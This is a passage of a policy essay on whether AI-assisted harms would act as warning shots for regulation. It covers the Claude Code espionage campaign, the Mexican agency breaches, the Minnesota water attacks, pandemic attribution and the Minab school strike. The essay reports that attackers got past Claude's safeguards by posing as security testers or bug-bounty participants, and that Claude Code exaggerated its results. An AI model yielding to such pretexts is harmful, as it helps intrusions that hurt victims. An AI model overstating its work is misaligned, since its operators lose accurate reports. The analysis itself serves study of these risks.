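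Investigators can't rerun a real attack without the AI to see whether it would still have succeeded, so they look at how skilled the attacker was, how fast the attack went and how much of the work the AI did. The AI's share of the work is the easiest of these to report but the least informative, because the attacker could have achieved the same result without AI even if it did most of the work.

### Two attacks with Claude

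Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. They told Claude they worked for a security company and were running legitimate tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Claude Code also exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

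The public saw little of the attack, because Anthropic did not name the victims and stealing files doesn't cut off anyone's power or water. Some security researchers complained that the company had not published the technical traces that would let others check its account. The evidence that an AI agent carried out the attack was strong, but a state's hackers could probably have broken into some of the same organizations without one. Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating him.

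The breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 is better evidence that AI makes a difference. According to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, one person used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine agencies, and Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, reports that the stolen data included 195 million taxpayer records, which is more than Mexico's population.

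An outside security company, Gambit Security, published the findings, so the case did not depend only on a developer's account. But Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) notes that the attacker was unknown. Nobody can therefore say how much the person could have done alone, and $p_0$ would be very different for a skilled professional than for a novice.

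People could also blame the agencies. Valverde's article treats the breach as a sign of weak control over passwords and too little human oversight, and recommends a stricter network design. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classified the breach as an AI incident because a hacker used an AI system in an attack that did harm (OECD, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data*, 2026). That rule is sensible for a database, but an attack can meet it even if the AI made no difference.

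Fixed Intel, a security news site, summarizes an investigation by Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, into an attack on a Mexican water utility. The attacker used AI but failed to get from the utility's office network to its control systems. Dragos warned that tools such as Claude make industrial systems easier to notice for attackers who were not looking for them, but said that hackers could not yet get AI agents to attack such systems on their own.

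### Gas lines and power cuts

The cyberattack that Americans have felt most directly came in May 2021, when a Russian-speaking criminal group locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, and demanded a ransom. The attack did not touch any industrial controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and paid $4.4 million. Drivers lined up for gasoline, and panic-buying made the shortage worse.

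Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid were far more sophisticated. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three electricity companies and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. A year later they briefly shut down a substation outside Kyiv. Security specialists studied both attacks for years, but few other people outside Ukraine took much notice.

The contrast suggests that people respond more to disruption in their own lives than to technical skill or physical damage. The comparison is rough because one event happened in the United States and the others in a country already at war. Still, it suggests that a crude AI-assisted attack would probably get more attention if it caused gas shortages than a sophisticated one would for stealing files.

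The Colonial Pipeline attack also led to reform. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reports that the Biden administration imposed security rules on pipelines and then on railroads, and that President Trump kept them, though he has cut many other regulations. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to extend the effort to water systems in March 2023, Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, a federal court halted the plan, and the EPA withdrew it.

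### Minnesota's water systems

In late July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

Hackers attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, though the state agency quoted by Fortune (2026) said that not every affected community lost service. By 10 August, officials knew of attacks in at least a dozen states. WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) reported on the first official document to connect Iran with the Minnesota attacks. US intelligence agencies were confident that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was responsible, but as of mid-August the government had not formally accused anyone. Trump blamed the states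 and said he didn't think it was Iran.

No one had confirmed that AI played a role in the attacks when the 2026 essay against waiting for warning shots discussed them, and McLaughlin and The Philadelphia Inquirer describe them in detail without mentioning any use of AI by the hackers. Even if the hackers used AI, it may have added little, because they targeted controllers that were open to the internet and still had their factory passwords. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos called these "very low-hanging fruit" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AI might have helped the hackers find so many targets at once, but it would also have helped that utilities across the country use the same equipment.

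The larger danger people recognized was that water systems were badly protected. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reports growing support for stricter oversight and more money for utilities. The American Water Works Association, which had sued to stop the EPA's plan in 2023, now said, "We need minimum requirements." A congressman from Arkansas, one of the three states that sued, had a bill to create such requirements.

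One argument for such rules is that authorities knew of no related attacks in Indiana, Maryland and New York, the three states known to have recent laws on assessing water systems' security. That is weak evidence. If the hackers had hit 12 of the 50 states at random, the chance that they would miss any particular three is

$$\frac{38}{50} \times \frac{37}{49} \times \frac{36}{48} \approx 0.43.$$

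Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, told McLaughlin that the attacks looked like "a shot across the bow from Iran". A warning shot in that older sense is about what an enemy might do next. If investigators later find that the hackers used AI, people may still see the attacks as a warning about Iran, because they already understand that explanation.

### Tracing a pathogen to a chatbot

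A pandemic started with AI's help would be sudden and terrifying, with victims in every town, but people might never learn that AI was involved. Investigators would have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate, find the person responsible, discover that this person had used AI, and show that the AI made a difference. If they had a 50% chance of succeeding at each step, they would have only about a 6% chance of completing all four.

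Investigators can mistake an attack for an accident. In the fall of 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, got food poisoning after eating at local restaurants. Health officials concluded that restaurant workers with poor hygiene had probably spread it. A year later, the leader of a nearby religious commune accused some of his followers of the poisoning, and investigators found the same strain of bacteria in the commune's laboratory. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen may carry no sign of whether its maker consulted a chatbot.

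The best evidence would probably be the AI company's records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, so a developer can sometimes detect such activity and tell the authorities. But the report can include only the cases that Anthropic noticed. Companies tend to keep a conversation longer if their systems flag it as dangerous. A request that gets past the safeguards may also go unflagged, so the company may already have deleted the records that investigators most need. A company might also prefer not to investigate thoroughly. The developer of an open-weight model has no records of what people do with it on their own computers.

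Police might find a suspect's conversations with an AI model on his laptop. These could show what he asked and how the model answered, but might not show whether he needed the answer, as in the alleged ricin plot in India. Keeping all conversations for longer would help investigators but reduce the privacy of many millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

All this would take months or years, but governments would have to respond much sooner. They would want vaccines, treatments and early detection, and AI would probably help with all three. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a scenario in which AI companies respond to such an attack by arguing that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they should therefore rush ahead with AI for pandemic defense.

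The 2001 anthrax attacks are a precedent for this kind of response. Somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The attacks led the country to expand its biodefense programs. By 2010 the government had spent billions of dollars on biodefense, and many more laboratories were working with dangerous pathogens. That year the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, which would mean that the attack came from inside such a program. An independent panel later said that the scientific evidence alone did not prove the FBI's conclusion.

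### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission that counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

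The US military had used Maven, a Palantir system that combines data from many sensors and suggests targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed. Other press reports mentioned warnings that had been ignored. In September, *Outlook India* reported that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to *Newsweek*, the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

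The strike was sudden and had more child victims than any other event involving AI in this account. People outside the military could see the ruined school, but only the military had the records of how it chose the target. Like the thalidomide children, the victims lived far from the legislators who might have acted, and this time in an enemy country. Trump had also publicly blamed Iran for it.

Some coverage blamed AI more than the evidence justified. Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blamed AI, and the title of the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* names Palantir's AI as the cause, but both articles describe AI as one of several contributing factors. The headlines after Air France Flight 447 erred in the other direction by concentrating on the pilots.

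It is hard to determine the AI's share in a mistaken strike, because old information and unheeded doubts can cause one without any AI. In 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had relied on outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target beforehand. The CIA later dismissed one employee and reprimanded six others.

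AI could still have made the mistake at Minab more likely. Maven did work that used to take human analysts hours, and some of those hours might have gone into checking. It also allowed many more strikes. *Newsweek* reported that the system helped hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If one target in 1,000 turned out to be a school, an air force that struck 100 targets a day would hit a school about every ten days, and one that struck 1,000 would hit a school about every day, even if AI had not made any single decision worse.

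David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The system reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei also said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. They may well be right, but that person could be a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a recommendation they had little time to check.

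In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quoted a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The 2026 essay against waiting for warning shots came out months later, yet it describes the American military as gaining a great deal from AI with no clear downside. Many officers may see it that way, but the Minab strike is an obvious downside.

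### Grades for two scenarios

The essay discusses cyberattacks on infrastructure and AI-made pandemics in more detail than the third kind of harm. The table paraphrases the essay's judgments on six of its eight criteria.

| Criterion | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Pandemic made with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, though defenders may fix flaws first | Plausible with present systems |
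| Visceral | Easily passes, because a vital service fails | Clearly passes |
| Sudden | Doubtful, if people get used to worsening attacks | Clearly passes |
| Unexpected | Only if the harm or the AI's part is extraordinary | Clearly passes |
| Attributed to AI | Fairly easy | A major problem |
| Producing backlash | Doubtful; demand for defensive AI is more likely | Lacking |

The essay also suggests that a severe pandemic might come too late to be a useful warning, because it would overwhelm governments while AI development continued.

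Its grade for attribution in cyberattacks seems too generous. It calls AI help in the next infrastructure attack essentially certain because capable tools are now so widespread. But if every hacker uses AI, finding it in one attack reveals little about whether it made a difference, just as finding lead in a child's blood revealed little when nearly every child had it. Investigators would need to know what the hacker could have done without AI, and they would have few similar attacks without AI for comparison.

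### Does backlash turn into defensive AI?

The essay predicts that anger about an AI-assisted cyberattack would mostly turn into demand for AI that defends against such attacks. Anthropic made this argument in its November 2025 report, saying it keeps developing such models because the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defense. After the water attacks, McLaughlin also described a Pentagon-funded project to train AI agents to defend water systems. In Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, government researchers used Claude to imitate attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant much faster than they could have without it. The time saved helps defenders find weaknesses, but it would also help attackers.

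Most of the response to the water attacks, however, had nothing to do with AI. Utilities and legislators wanted passwords changed, equipment taken off the internet, minimum standards and federal money. This is imperfect evidence of how people would respond to an AI attack, because nobody had shown that the hackers used AI, but it suggests that people turn first to the cheapest defense, which may be a new password. The advice is similar even when AI is the stated danger. The Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries' intelligence agencies, warned that AI models able to launch overwhelming cyberattacks were months away. Olivia Shen of the USSC, an Australian research center, took this to mean that breaches will happen and people should prepare.

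Defense and restraint can also go together. Anthropic has strengthened its models' safeguards against biology work that could help someone build a weapon, according to an Associated Press story on WDBO. This limits what people can do with AI but falls well short of the halt to development that the essay argues for. After the discoveries in cryptography, the US government reportedly stopped some AI research altogether.

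The case for defensive AI is strongest where defenders can act as fast as attackers. A company can repair a website within hours of finding a flaw. Mike Searight, a former city technology chief, told McLaughlin that the small computers that open valves and dose chemicals at a water plant are harder to fix. The manufacturer has to certify each fix, the plant may have to shut down, and sometimes no fix exists. Finding flaws faster with AI does not remove those delays. The essay accepts that people might lose faith in defensive AI if serious disruption continued, and this seems most likely to happen with equipment that takes years to replace.

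### When misuse points to the technology

An attack by someone with no relevant skill would provide the clearest evidence, because almost all of it would be due to the AI. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's claim that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. One case in the company's September 2026 report involved Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws, but computing students already have some relevant skill. The evidence would be more convincing if police caught someone like a shop assistant with no training, and his laptop showed that he had failed for months on his own and then succeeded in a weekend with an AI system.

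Without waiting for such a case, researchers can give beginners a harmless version of the task, let half of them use AI, and compare the results. This experiment measures $p_0$ and $p_1$ directly, which no criminal investigation can do, but it has no victims and would rarely make the news.

If the same safeguard failed against unrelated attackers, attention would also shift to the technology, as it did after the second 737 MAX crash. Something like this may already have happened. The Chinese group posed as employees of a security company, a trick Anthropic described in November 2025. The attack on the Mexican agencies began the next month, and the attacker first posed as a participant in a bug bounty program, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. The two pretexts are similar, and both attackers got a great deal of help from Claude. The comparison with the 737 MAX is imperfect, because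 legitimate testers make the same requests and a developer cannot simply refuse them all. The second attack would have revealed more about Anthropic's new safeguards if the company had said in November how often they should stop such a pretext.

If a developer had ignored warnings, people could blame it as well as the attacker. In 1982, somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area, and seven people died. Although this was murder, and the police never charged anyone with it, regulators required tamper-resistant packaging within weeks. The manufacturer had not ignored any warning and recalled the capsules nationwide, but the bottles were obviously too easy to open and reseal. People would have been angrier if managers had shelved a memo from their own staff about the danger, and the scandal experiments suggest that anger increases support for regulating a whole industry.

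The allegation that OpenAI did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada comes close to this. The company's systems had flagged the user, so the dispute is about what the company should have done with that information. Critics can accuse it of negligence without claiming that ChatGPT made the shooting possible. To show a fault in the technology as well, they would need evidence that the model had helped with the attack and would help others who asked.
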